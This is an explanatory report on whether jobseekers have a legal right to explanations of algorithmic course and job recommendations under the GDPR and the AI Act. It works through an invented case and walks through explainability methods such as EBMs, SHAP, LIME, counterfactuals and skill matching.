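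The Omnibus limits how the Act applies to older systems, meaning those put on the market or into service before the classification rules apply. The Act as a whole, which seems to include Article 86, applies to the operators of these systems only if the design changes significantly afterwards. An organisation can even buy another copy of the same model later and stay exempt, as long as the design is the same. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes. If Ana's employment service keeps its present software unchanged, she may have to wait until then for a right that is formally in force today. A private recruitment agency with an unchanged system might never have to provide an explanation under Article 86.

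### Ana receives advice

Suppose the software ranks the care-assistant course first and the caseworker recommends it, but Ana is free to choose another course or none. The service has not taken a decision about her, so neither Article 22 of the GDPR nor Article 86 of the AI Act clearly applies, even though her choice may affect the rest of her working life.

She can still use the general right of access under Article 15 to ask for the data the service holds about her, and she can have mistakes corrected, such as a wrong entry for her driving licence. The data should include results the software has generated about her, since the CJEU treated CK's credit profile as something CK could ask to see. Ana might learn that the care course scored 81 and bus driving 64, and that her record shows no driving licence. She would have no clear right to learn whether the missing licence caused the difference.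 Article 15(1)(h) requires an explanation "at least" for automated decisions, so the service may offer one for advice too, and a lawyer might argue that it sometimes must. The CJEU's judgment concerned automated decisions and did not establish such a duty for advice.

In practice, advice can be hard to distinguish from a decision. If the service cuts Ana's benefits because she declines the course, it has made a decision, even if it called the course a recommendation in its letter. It may also have made an earlier decision when it used her profiling score to offer her retraining at all. She could ask for an explanation of that earlier decision if it harmed her and met the other conditions, but the explanation would not cover why care work came first.

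The hardest case is a list that leaves out an option. If the caseworker shows Ana the five top-ranked courses and bookkeeping is sixth, she may never learn that the service would have paid for it. Ana could argue that the service has decided which opportunities to offer her. The service could reply that every adviser has to select, and that she was free to ask about other courses. Her argument is stronger if the service funds only the courses on the list, and weaker if she can look up the full catalogue herself.

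The law is even less likely to protect people who ask a general-purpose chatbot whether to quit a job, because the company behind the chatbot makes no decision about them and they choose what to do next.

There is a reasonable case for requiring explanations only for decisions, not for advice. People can ignore advice, whereas a refusal takes away an option whether or not they agree. They also receive so much advice that a legal duty to explain each piece would burden every college and careers website. But this case assumes that people can judge advice without knowing the reasons for it. Someone who later finds out that the advice was bad also has no decision to appeal against, while someone refused a course may be able to appeal within weeks.

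### Ana is refused funding

Suppose Ana turns down the care course and asks the service to pay for a bookkeeping course. The software gives the course a low score, and the service refuses. The refusal is clearly a decision with serious consequences. The courts in CK's case applied the GDPR's rules to a phone contract worth €10 a month, so it would be hard to argue that losing a year's training matters less.

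Whether Ana has a right to an explanation under the GDPR depends on what the caseworker did. If the software rejected her application automatically, she has that right. If the caseworker approved the rejection without looking any further, she has a good argument based on the SCHUFA ruling, because the score in effect decided the outcome. That ruling was about a private company relying on another company's score, so a court would have to extend it to a public service that uses its own. If the caseworker considered the score alongside what he knew about Ana and local employers, and could have approved the course, the decision was probably not solely automated, and the right would not apply.

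As a result, the more responsibility the caseworker takes, the less Ana can demand under the GDPR. The usual justification is that a human decision-maker can give reasons himself. The caseworker can explain his own part, but if he relied on a score that nobody had explained to him, he can only tell her that the score was low.

Article 86 should cover this mixed case if the software counts as high-risk and the transitional period is over. The software seems most likely to qualify under the entry for public benefits, since the service is deciding whether to give Ana money for retraining. The service might object that this money is not an "essential" benefit, and the wording leaves room for dispute. Ana would also have to consider the refusal harmful to her fundamental rights. That condition should be easier to meet, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes access to vocational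 training.

An explanation under Article 86 would have to cover the score's role in the decision, for example that the caseworker saw it before he read Ana's application and treated it as the main reason to refuse. It is less clear whether "the main elements of the decision" include the reasons for the score itself. If they do not, Ana would learn how much the software mattered but not why it scored her as it did. AlgoSoc mentions another route, asking a court under national law for the system's technical documentation, logs and instructions. That might reveal more, but few people in Ana's position would go to court over a bookkeeping course.

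If the GDPR right applies, a useful explanation could be short. The service might tell Ana that it pays for a course when the software predicts at least a 60% chance of being in work a year after finishing it. It might add that the software predicted 52% for her if she took bookkeeping, and would have predicted 63% if her record had shown a year of office experience. (These figures are invented.) Ana could answer that she did the warehouse's stock accounts for three years and that nobody had recorded it. She might also want to know how often the software's predictions turn out to be right, but the explanation the CJEU described does not have to include this.

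## How is a recommendation from tabular data explained?

Most of what an employment service knows about a jobseeker fits in a table, with a row for each person and a column for each fact, such as age, last occupation or driving licence. Data scientists call these columns features. A model turns a jobseeker's row into a number, and an explanation has to connect that number to the entries in the row. Developers can either use an interpretable model or explain any other model with a post-hoc method.

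Suppose the software predicts that Ana has a 74% chance of completing the care-assistant course. It uses only two facts about her: a good biology grade from school, and the two years she spent looking after her father, which her caseworker has now entered as care work. (The example and its figures are invented.)

### Additive models

A scorecard gives fixed points for each fact, which is easy to follow but crude. If it subtracts one point for every ten years of age, the step from 20 to 30 counts the same as the step from 50 to 60. An additive model also adds up one contribution per feature, but it replaces the fixed points with a curve, so age can matter a lot at one stage of life and hardly at all at another.

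Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, present a modern version, the explainable boosting machine (EBM):

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the prediction, here the chance that Ana completes the course. β₀ is a starting value that is the same for everyone. Each fⱼ is the curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a grid for a pair of features whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The link function g converts the prediction to a scale on which the contributions add up. For a probability p, that scale is usually the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 50% and keeps the prediction between 0% and 100% whatever the sum is.

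Suppose Ana's score starts at 0. Her biology grade adds 0.41, her care work adds 0.32, and their combination adds another 0.32. The total is 1.05, which converts to 74%. Without the combination term, it would be 0.73, or 67%. Her caseworker can find Ana's value on each curve, read off its contribution and add it to the others.

The computer learns the curves from the records of past trainees, in many small steps:

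1. It gives everyone the same prediction and works out how wrong this is for each person.
2. It takes one feature, such as age, and fits a very small decision tree (a few yes-or-no questions, such as "over 35?") that predicts those errors from age alone.
3. It adds a small fraction of the tree's result to the age curve and recalculates the errors.
4. It does the same for every other feature in turn, then goes back to the first. For the best results, Nori and colleagues recommend 5,000 rounds and a fraction of 0.01.
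5. It ranks the possible pairs of features and fits grids for the most useful ones. The default is the top ten, according to *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023).

The computer also repeats the training on random subsamples of the data and averages the results. Since each tree in the main rounds uses only one feature, all the trees for age add up to a single curve with jumps in it. Training in small steps matters because age and years of work experience tend to rise together, and if the first step were large, the age curve could absorb an effect that belongs to experience. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) explains that with small steps the order of the features makes no significant difference.

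A person can read such a model and still find it unreasonable. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026), which uses EBMs to control turbines, warns that an expert may be unable to justify the model's explanations with what is known in the field. It proposes training the most accurate model first, then removing or adding terms on an expert's advice, even if this reduces accuracy somewhat. A careers service could likewise remove a term whose curve its caseworkers consider absurd.

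### How much accuracy does a readable model cost?

In *Transparent and Fair Profiling in Employment Services*, Räz (2025) used Swiss jobseekers' records from 2014 to 2019 to test models that predict long-term unemployment. The records covered between 164,000 and 181,000 people a year, with 57 features for each person. People counted as long-term unemployed if they drew unemployment benefits in each of the first twelve months, as about one in five did. Räz trained every model on one year's records and tested it on the next, keeping 2019 for the final test.

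Logistic regression, which is essentially a scorecard, and an EBM were the two interpretable models of the five. The other three combine hundreds of decision trees, too many for anyone to follow. Räz measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who became long-term unemployed than to a randomly chosen one who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

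| Model | Can people read it? | AUC, average for 2015–2018 | AUC, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | No | 0.772 | 0.7619 |
| Gradient boosting | No | 0.769 | 0.7504 |
| Explainable boosting machine | Yes | 0.765 | 0.7593 |
| Random forest | No | 0.753 | 0.7435 |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.749 | 0.7589 |

In the final test, XGBoost, the best black-box model, beat the EBM by 0.0026, which means it would put about 26 more out of every 10,000 pairs of jobseekers in the right order. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth. Räz thinks this is not quite right, since XGBoost won every year, but the loss of accuracy he found is very small.

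Logistic regression, which Räz describes as the most popular model for this purpose in OECD countries, clearly trailed the EBM in the earlier years but came within 0.0004 of it in 2019. Räz does not know why. He acknowledges that a service already using logistic regression therefore has less reason to change than the earlier results suggest. None of the models predicts very well. Even XGBoost put nearly a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order. When Räz set an EBM's threshold to catch 80% of those who would become long-term unemployed, the model classified only 63% of people correctly.

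A model with 57 curves and 30 grids is too large to read in practice, so Räz also tried to simplify it. Dropping up to a third of the features reduced accuracy only slightly, and a model with only five still had an AUC just under 0.74. The curve for previous income had sharp spikes that an expert judged to be artefacts of the training data. Someone whose salary fell on a spike would get a different risk score from someone who earned almost the same, and no caseworker could justify the difference. Smoothing the curve reduced accuracy modestly and gave it a plausible shape, with risk rising with income up to about 4,000 Swiss francs, falling until about 6,000 and then rising again. A black-box model might contain the same kind of spike, but nobody would find it by reading the model.

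These results come from one country, which does not currently use statistical profiling. Räz also warns that some entries may date from after the prediction would have been made, and so leak information about the outcome. This would make all the models look better than they are, though he expects their ranking to stay roughly the same.

The evidence is thinner for recommending jobs than for predicting risk. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Job Recommendation Systems* (Tran, 2023), a master's thesis, found that explainable boosting machines (EBMs) could perform as well as a more complex type of recommender on data from a 2012 competition. Other developers use a black-box model and explain its output afterwards. *Applications of eXplainable Artificial Intelligence in Public Employment Services Decision Support Systems* (Kooistra, 2024) took this approach with XGBoost for Swiss jobseekers.

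### Shapley values and SHAP

If people cannot read the contributions directly from the model, a feature attribution method has to estimate them. The best-known approach uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's winnings among its players. In Ana's case, they divide the difference between the model's prediction for her and a baseline among the facts about her.

Suppose the software predicts a 0.50 chance that she completes the course when it knows neither fact, 0.60 when it knows only her biology grade, 0.58 when it knows only her care work, and 0.74 when it knows both. The two facts together have added 0.24. The contribution of each depends on which one comes first, so the method tries both orders and takes the average:

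| Order | Biology grade adds | Care work adds |
|---|---|---|
| Biology grade first | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 | 0.74 − 0.60 = 0.14 |
| Care work first | 0.74 − 0.58 = 0.16 | 0.58 − 0.50 = 0.08 |
| Average | 0.13 | 0.11 |

The attributions of 0.13 for the biology grade and 0.11 for the care work add up to exactly 0.24. Alone, the grade contributes 0.10 and the care work 0.08, a total of 0.18. The other 0.06 is an interaction, which appears only when the software has both facts, and the method gives half of it to each. Ana sees only the 0.13 for the biology grade, not that 0.10 comes from the grade alone and 0.03 from its interaction with the care work.

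With more features, the calculation covers every possible order. For feature i out of M features, the Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of the other features, including the empty group. |S| is the number of features in the group, and v(S) is the average prediction when only those features are known. The first bracket is the share of all possible feature orders in which the features in S, and no others, come before feature i. The second bracket is the change in the average prediction when feature i is also known. With two features, there are two possible orders, and each counts for half.

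Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based their method, SHAP, on Shapley values. They proved that these values are the only way to divide a prediction into one number per feature that meets three conditions. The numbers must add up to the prediction, and a missing feature must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are known, its number must not fall.

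The exact calculation soon becomes impossible as the number of features grows. The 57 features in the Swiss data form about 144 quadrillion groups. SHAP therefore estimates the values, often by making simplifying assumptions, such as that the features are independent. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes a faster version for models made of decision trees. In a field experiment, researchers showed SHAP explanations to employment counsellors.

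For Ana, the result could read: "The software estimates your chance of completing the course at 74%. Without information about your biology grade or your care work, the estimate would have been 50%. The grade accounts for 13 of the extra 24 percentage points, and the care work for 11."

### LIME

A small enough piece of a curve looks almost straight. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, used this idea for LIME, which explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the black box's behaviour around that case. LIME creates thousands of imaginary people by altering Ana's record, gets the model's prediction for each, and gives more weight to those who resemble her most. It then fits a linear model, in effect a scorecard, to these predictions. The points on that scorecard are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

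L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f is the black box, x is Ana and z is one of the imaginary people. The weight πₓ(z) shrinks as z becomes less like Ana, so L is large if g reproduces the black box badly near her. Ω penalizes complexity, which keeps the list of reasons short.

With two facts, four records are possible: Ana's own, one without the grade, one without the care work, and one without either. If her own record has a weight of 1, those lacking one fact 0.5, and the one lacking both 0.25, the best-fitting scorecard starts at 0.47 and adds 0.14 for the biology grade and 0.12 for the care work. Both contributions are higher than the Shapley values because LIME gives more weight to records close to Ana's, where removing either fact lowers the prediction most. With the starting value, they add up to 0.73 rather than 0.74 because a linear scorecard cannot fit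 all four predictions exactly. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's calculation produces Shapley values if the weights follow a particular formula, but LIME's usual weights do not follow it.

Those weights have to be chosen. If "near Ana" includes nearly everyone, LIME describes the model in general rather than her case. If it includes almost nobody, the estimate rests on very few distinct cases. With many features, LIME also has to draw the imaginary people at random, so two runs for Ana may produce different lists. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats it as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

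Sometimes no straight line fits the model well, even for people similar to Ana. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the simple model reproduces the black box's predictions and showing the user the result. This is sensible because a caseworker could then ignore a list of reasons that barely matches the model's behaviour.

Developers also have to choose the explanation's units. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that a linear model fitted to probabilities can produce impossible values, such as 110%. Using log-odds avoids this, but then Ana would read that her care work added 0.32, a number that means little to most people.

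### What an attribution cannot tell Ana

An attribution always compares Ana with a baseline. If the service compared her only with people who have the same biology grade but are otherwise like the original group, the baseline would be 0.60. The software would then attribute nothing to the grade and the full 0.14 to the care work, even though the model and its prediction would be unchanged. "Your biology grade made no difference" and "your biology grade mattered most" can both be correct, so the explanation has to state the comparison group.

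Correlated features cause a different problem. To measure what Ana's age contributes, SHAP has to estimate what the model would predict without it. If SHAP treats age and work experience as independent, it will combine her eleven years in the warehouse with ages as low as 17, and the attribution will partly depend on the model's predictions for people who could not exist. If it instead uses only ages that fit her experience, a feature the model never uses can get credit because it is correlated with one the model does use. For example, if women more often have care work on their records, gender could appear among the reasons even though the model has no access to it. That might help someone looking for indirect discrimination, but it would mislead Ana about how the model calculated her recommendation.

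Most importantly for Ana's plans, an attribution is not a causal effect. The 0.13 for her biology grade does not mean that an evening class in biology would raise anyone's chances by 13 percentage points. People with good grades may complete the course because they are used to studying or had an easier start in life. An additive model has the same limit, even if its curves show the calculation faithfully. Räz gives a fictitious example of a caseworker who sees that risk rises with previous income above 6,000 francs and advises a client to expect a lower salary. Räz notes that the advice assumes previous income is closely related to what the client expects. It also assumes that lower expectations would shorten the client's unemployment, which the curve does not show.

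Attributions are more dependable for finding mistakes in the model. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical data set where the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. If a developer saw an ID number among the main reasons, they would know at once that the model had learned something useless. An employment service could look for case numbers or office codes among the reasons for recommending the care course.

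### Counterfactual explanations

Suppose the service recommends a course if the predicted chance of completing it is at least 60%. Ana could receive a different explanation: "If your biology grade had been missing from your record, the software would have predicted 58%, and we would not have recommended this course." Without the care work, the prediction would have been exactly 60%, and the service would still have recommended the course. Ana could not have worked out the effect of the missing grade from the attributions. Subtracting the grade's 13 points from 74% gives 61%, which is above the threshold. This is higher than the actual 58% because the attribution includes only half of the interaction.

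This counterfactual fills in a missing entry in Ana's record. If the record showed that she had failed biology, the prediction might be lower than 58%, but the service would have to run the model again to find out.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations for automated decisions. In their example, a person was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have received one with £45,000. To find a counterfactual for Ana, a computer searches for the record x′ that differs least from her record x and still gives a different result. This requires only the ability to run the model, so a company could explain a refusal while keeping its formula secret. Wachter and colleagues wanted people to get these explanations even when a human had taken part in the decision, which would cover cases that the GDPR's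 right to an explanation misses.

"Smallest" needs a definition, because one more certificate and five fewer years of age have no natural common scale. Someone has to decide how much each change counts, and that decision determines which explanation Ana sees. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest offering several counterfactuals and considering which facts a person can change, since the closest counterfactual may be impossible to act on.

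A counterfactual can be informative even when it describes a change the person can't make. Ana can't act on "If you were 34, we would have paid for the bookkeeping course", but she learns from it that her age counted against her, which may be a reason to complain. The service should keep counterfactuals that explain a decision separate from those that recommend what to do next. If it removed age from both, it would hide something she might want to challenge.

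### Counterfactuals as career advice

Mazzine Barbosa de Oliveira, Goethals and colleagues (2023) studied this second use in *Unveiling the Potential of Counterfactuals Explanations in Employability*, using nearly 1.4 million sets of skills from VDAB, the Flemish public employment service. They trained a black-box model to predict how many jobs each set would at least partly match, and counted the top tenth as having a high "job reach". For 1,000 sets, which they treated as CVs, they then searched for the fewest changes that would move each into the top group.

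With 5,000 possible skills, the computer cannot try every combination. The search is therefore greedy: it tries single changes, keeps the most promising and builds on it until the classification changes. This is not certain to find the smallest change, but it took less than a minute on average and needed 3.33 changes. Mazzine Barbosa de Oliveira and colleagues also changed the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest for the same CVs, one after another:

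| Method | 1 change | 2 changes | 3 changes | 4 changes | 5 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual search | 9.1% | 20.5% | 40.2% | 97.6% | 100% |
| SHAP | 6.9% | 14.0% | 20.4% | 25.0% | 27.2% |
| LIME | 3.7% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 6.6% | 6.7% |

The percentages are the share of CVs that reached the top group. The comparison was uneven because only the counterfactual search was designed to change the classification, and Mazzine Barbosa de Oliveira and colleagues call the result unsurprising. They recommend LIME and SHAP for people who want to know how each feature affects a score. But the table shows the risk of treating a list of attributions as advice on what to change. A jobseeker who worked on the five features that LIME ranked highest would almost always have stayed in the lower group.

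They also counted which missing skills appeared most often in the counterfactuals for people with IT qualifications. Adding the top four moved 70.5% of these people into the high-reach group, whereas adding the four skills employers requested most moved only 5.1%. An employment service could use such a list to decide which courses to offer, because the list accounts for the skills people already have.

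All these successes were measured within the model, and nobody learned a skill or got a job. The model also does not account for how long a skill takes to learn, so four changes might mean four short courses or two degrees.

Even a possible change may not work in practice. Mazzine Barbosa de Oliveira and colleagues describe a model that would approve someone if their salary rose from 7,000 to 9,000. The model approves the person if they get a raise, but still rejects them if they get the higher salary by changing employer, because other facts about them have changed too. The counterfactual was based on everything else staying the same. Retraining changes many things at once. By the time Ana finished her course, she would be a year older and have been out of work for longer, and both might lower the prediction that the certificate was supposed to raise. The service might also have replaced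 the model by then, and the new one might give the certificate no weight.

Developers can rule out impossible changes, penalize difficult ones, or offer several routes and let the person choose. Ana could then reject any route that leads to night work. But nobody can set such rules by hand for every combination of 5,000 skills, and methods that learn from data which changes are realistic can make mistakes.

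### When explanations disagree

LIME gave Ana 0.14 and 0.12 where SHAP gave her 0.13 and 0.11. With more features and a more complicated model, the two methods can differ on which features matter. *Trusting the Explainers* (Swamy, Du and colleagues, 2023) compared them on neural networks that predicted whether students would pass nine university courses. Each network used 110 features of students' online behaviour, such as how often they paused a video or how early they opened a quiz. LIME and SHAP picked very different features for the same course, and the choice of method affected the results more than the choice of course. They also differed on whether opening quizzes early counted for or against a student.

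Part of the disagreement between LIME and SHAP comes from their settings, since LIME listed at most ten features by default while SHAP spread small amounts over many. The methods also measure different things. SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and a baseline among the features, while LIME describes how the prediction changes when a record changes slightly. Both can work as intended and still disagree, and a caseworker who sees only one won't know that the other would have produced different reasons.

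Swamy and colleagues then asked university educators which explanations they trusted. After five pilot interviews, they spoke to 21 who taught science, engineering or computing. Each educator considered two courses and first picked the features they expected to matter most. They then saw three unlabelled explanations for each course: one from LIME, one from SHAP, and one that the researchers had made misleading by swapping the signs of passing and failing.

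The educators' preferences varied greatly between courses. For one programming course, eight out of ten trusted SHAP most. For the online version of the same course, the misleading explanation was the most popular, with four votes out of ten. Overall, the misleading explanation received 12 of the 42 votes, compared with the 14 expected from random choice. Only three of the 21 educators chose the same method both times.

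Swamy and colleagues conclude that the educators trusted whichever explanation matched their existing beliefs. This is plausible and fits what Bhattacharya and Verbert's jobseekers said about feedback that confirmed their view of themselves, but the direct evidence is weak. The features the educators had picked beforehand agreed with the explanation they later trusted in only 26% of cases, and testing the conclusion would require knowing how often their picks agreed with the explanations they rejected. Some educators may have found the charts hard to read. They were also judging averages for whole courses, and reasons for advising one student might be easier to judge.

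Even so, 18 of the 21 drew at least one idea for improving a course from the explanations, such as shorter videos or quizzes spread more evenly over the term. An idea based on a misleading explanation might still be good for a course, because a lecturer can try it for a term and drop it. Ana's caseworker cannot test a reason for retraining this way.

A larger comparison, reported in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (Swamy, 2025), also found systematic differences between five explanation methods applied to the same predictions for the same students. Swamy responded mainly by developing models that are interpretable from the start. An employment service that used an additive model would not have to choose between conflicting explanations of its calculation, because the model simply adds up terms that can be read directly, but it would still have to decide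 which terms to show Ana.

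## How is a recommendation from text explained?

The software that ranks courses for Ana may use her CV instead of a table. It compares the CV with each course description and puts the most similar course first. An explanation then cannot refer to a column for her biology grade or driving licence, because the software has only two texts and a number for how similar they are. Developers can try to find out which parts of the texts produced that number, or they can design the system to compare named items, such as skills.

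### From two texts to one number

The simplest matchers count words. Suppose Ana's CV reads "Packed warehouse orders and kept stock records. Looked after father at home." The course description reads "Support elderly residents in a home, keep medication records, work nights." (Both are invented, and much shorter than real ones.) The computer drops words like "and", reduces the others to their basic forms, and turns each text into a vector, a list with one number for every word in the vocabulary. The number is 1 if the text contains the word and 0 if it does not. The similarity of the two vectors a and b is usually the cosine:

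cos(a, b) = Σ aₖbₖ / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖)

The top line multiplies the two numbers for each word k and adds up the results, so only words that occur in both texts count. Dividing by the vector lengths in the bottom line stops long texts from scoring higher just because they contain more words. Each of these texts has nine words left, so each vector has a length of √9, or 3. The texts share "keep", "record" and "home", which gives a similarity of 3/9, or 0.33.

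Real systems often use a refinement called TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that are frequent in one text and rare in others. The score is still easy to explain, because each part of it comes from a particular word. In Ana's case, each shared word adds 0.11, but none of them is a good reason to become a care assistant. Her records were about stock, and "home" means her father's house in one text and a care home in the other. Her experience of looking after him adds nothing to the score, because the course description uses different words for this.

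Many newer matchers use a language model to produce the vectors. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a vector of perhaps several hundred numbers. It adjusts these vectors to reflect the surrounding words, and the matcher then often averages them. The vectors for "looked after father" and "support elderly residents" can now be close, even if one text is in French. But no single number in the vector represents caring or record-keeping. Ana can see from a similarity of 0.62 that the texts are alike, but not what they have in common.

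Similar texts can also be a poor match. *OKRA* (Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev, 2025) gives the example of an attorney's CV and a vacancy for a legal assistant. Both are about legal work, but the attorney is probably not looking for that job.

### Tracing the score to words

One way to find out what a phrase contributed is to delete it and recalculate the score. If the language model gives Ana's CV and the course a similarity of 0.62, and this falls to 0.40 without "looked after father", the phrase added 0.22. LIME and SHAP do this more systematically, with many combinations of deletions.

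A phrase in the CV only counts because of something in the course description, however. To find out what, the computer can delete phrases from both:

| | Full course description | Without "support elderly residents" |
|---|---|---|
| Full CV | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Without "looked after father" | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Ana's phrase adds 0.22 with the full course description, but only 0.07 when "support elderly residents" is removed. The other 0.15 therefore depends on the two phrases occurring together, and the explanation can show them side by side.

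If the matcher simply averages the token vectors, it can get such pairs without deleting anything. For a CV with n tokens and a description with m tokens,

a · b = (1/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢ · vⱼ

where uᵢ and vⱼ are the vectors of the individual tokens. Every pair of tokens has an exact share of the total. A CV of 200 tokens and a description of 300 form 60,000 pairs, though, so the software can only show the largest. The shares are also less precise than they look. The model has already mixed information from neighbouring words into each vector, so the share credited to "father" may really be due to "looked after".

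Deletion has different weaknesses. It leaves broken sentences, which may affect the model's output in odd ways. If Ana's CV mentions her caring experience twice, deleting either mention alone may barely change the score, making the experience look unimportant.

Pairs of phrases are still useful to Ana, because she can judge whether looking after her father was like supporting residents in a home. But the method only shows what made the texts similar. "Work nights" resembles nothing in her CV, so the method would not list it as a reason, even though it matters more to her than any other phrase in the description.

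### Attention weights

Many models that process text calculate attention weights. To combine several items, such as the words in a sentence or the jobs in a career, the model gives each item a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and takes a weighted average. The weights are available as soon as the model has made its prediction, so developers often display them as an explanation, for example by colouring the words with the highest weights.

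*Explainable Career Path Predictions using Neural Models* (Schellingerhout, Medentsiy and Marx) uses attention this way to predict people's next occupation. The data covered the careers of 113,724 people registered with Randstad in the Netherlands, with up to 25 jobs each. One of the models calculates a weight for each feature of a job, such as the employer or the person's skills at the time, and another weight for the job as a whole. A recruiter can therefore see which job counted most in the prediction, and which of its features counted most. The explainable models predicted about as well as similar models without explanations.

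Researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain anything. The main objection is that a weight shows how much of an item goes into the mixture, but not how the item affects the result. Suppose a model scoring the care course for Ana gives her warehouse job a weight of 0.8 and a value of −0.1, and her caring experience a weight of 0.2 and a value of +2. The warehouse job then contributes −0.08 to the score, and the caring experience contributes +0.40. Displaying the weights would make the warehouse job look like the main reason for the recommendation, although it slightly lowered the score. Schellingerhout and colleagues think attention gives lay users an acceptable amount of explanation, but warn that it does not separate positive from negative contributions.

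Another objection is that different weights can produce the same prediction. If Ana had two nearly identical warehouse jobs, the model could give most of the weight to either without changing the prediction, so an explanation that singled one out would be arbitrary.

Defenders of attention can fairly reply that the weights are part of the calculation, whereas LIME only estimates from outside what a model does. The model did use these particular weights, even if others would have worked equally well, so they are a partial record of the calculation. But someone who sees "warehouse" coloured bright red will assume that it was the reason for the recommendation. The employment service can check whether it was by removing the item with the highest weight and running the model again. If the care course still comes first with much the same score, the caseworker should not tell Ana that her warehouse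 job was the reason.

### Matching skills

Instead of explaining a comparison of whole texts, a system can extract the skills from each text and compare those. Mentec, Miklós and colleagues, in *Conversational recommendations for job recruiters*, describe such a system, which uses ESCO, a European classification that arranges skills in a hierarchy from general to specific. It works in four steps:

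1. A language model assigns each skill in the CV and the vacancy to an entry in ESCO, so that "back-end development" and "server-side development" count as the same skill. It chose the right branch 99% of the time at the top of the hierarchy and 91% of the time four levels further down.
2. The system calculates how similar two skills are from their places in the hierarchy. If the hierarchy has D levels, and h is the number of levels one has to go up to find a category that contains both skills, their similarity is (D − h)/D.
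3. For each skill in the vacancy, it finds the most similar skill in the CV.
4. It averages these similarities to get the score.

Suppose a fuller version of Ana's CV mentions helping her father to wash and dress, keeping stock records and lifting heavy loads. The course prepares people for work that requires four skills. With a hierarchy of four levels (the positions here are invented, not ESCO's), the comparison could look like this:

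| Skill required | Ana's closest skill | Levels up to a shared category | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people wash and dress | Helping her father wash and dress | 0 | 1 |
| Keeping care records | Keeping stock records | 1 | 0.75 |
| Moving people safely | Lifting heavy loads | 3 | 0.25 |
| Calming people with dementia | None | 4 | 0 |

Her score is the average, 0.5. Mentec and colleagues suggest turning each match into a sentence that names the shared category. For Ana, it could be "Keeping stock records is close to keeping care records because both are record-keeping." The sentence is faithful because the system calculated the similarity from that category.

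The explanation also shows which choices went into the score. Mentec and colleagues let the recruiter use the weakest or the strongest match instead of the average, which would give Ana a score of 0 or 1 for the same CV and course. The recruiter can also change how much each skill counts. If Ana's caseworker knows that the college teaches dementia care from the beginning, he can set that skill's weight to zero, and her score rises to 0.67.

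A hierarchy organises skills, but it is not evidence that someone who has one skill can easily learn another. Ana may have kept perfect stock records and still find it hard to judge which changes in a resident's condition are worth writing down. A skill may be missing from the table because she does not have it, because she left it out of her CV, or because the software failed to recognise it. "Looked after father" does not name a skill, so the software might extract nothing from it. Ana can at least see the gap in the table and correct it, which she could not do with a similarity of 0.62. Night work would still be missing from the table, because it is not a skill.

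Even a complete account of the score may not explain why someone received a recommendation. In a test with 6,181 CVs and as many job offers, Mentec and colleagues found that always recommending the ten best CVs for each job would leave out almost two thirds of the CVs entirely. When they instead chose CVs at random, with better chances for higher scores, nearly every CV was recommended for some job, but the average score of the recommendations fell from 0.98 to 0.74. Random selection may well be fairer, but a candidate it passes over has partly been unlucky, and a diagram of matching skills would not show that.

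### Paths through a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things. One link might connect Ana to record-keeping, a skill she has, and another might connect record-keeping to the job of care assistant. A path from the person to the recommended option can then serve as the reason.

*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a film recommender. The explanation links *Interstellar*, which the user watched, to the recommended film, *Dark Water*, because both are dramas. Every step is true, but the same path would lead equally well to any other drama. "You can both keep records and lift loads" would be a similarly weak reason for Ana to choose care work, since it applies to dozens of jobs. A path is more informative when it goes through a feature that fewer options share.

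A path is a faithful explanation if the recommender used it to choose the option. The film recommender's paths are faithful because it searches for paths from the user and recommends the films it reaches. Other systems choose the option first and then look for a connecting path. In a large graph, they will nearly always find one, whatever the real reason for the choice.

### OKRA

OKRA, Schellingerhout's job-matching network, combines a graph with text and attention. The 2025 paper tests it on data from a recruitment agency and Zhaopin, a Chinese job site.

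The graph comes from the agency's tables. A table of candidates' skills, for example, becomes links from candidates to skills. A program adds links that follow from these facts, such as the broader occupational group to which a job belongs. For each combination of a candidate and a vacancy, it then follows random paths of up to seven steps through the graph and saves the result as a separate small graph. Ana's graph for a job in a care home might contain her CV, her warehouse job, related occupations, her languages and the text of the vacancy.

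A language model turns the CV and the vacancy into vectors. All other items in the graph start with random numbers. OKRA then updates every item's vector with information from its neighbours. It processes the graph from two directions, once starting from the candidate and once from the vacancy, which allows different explanations for candidates and companies. Each direction has separate attention weights for evidence supporting the match and evidence against it. This separation is meant to solve the problem that attention weights have no sign.

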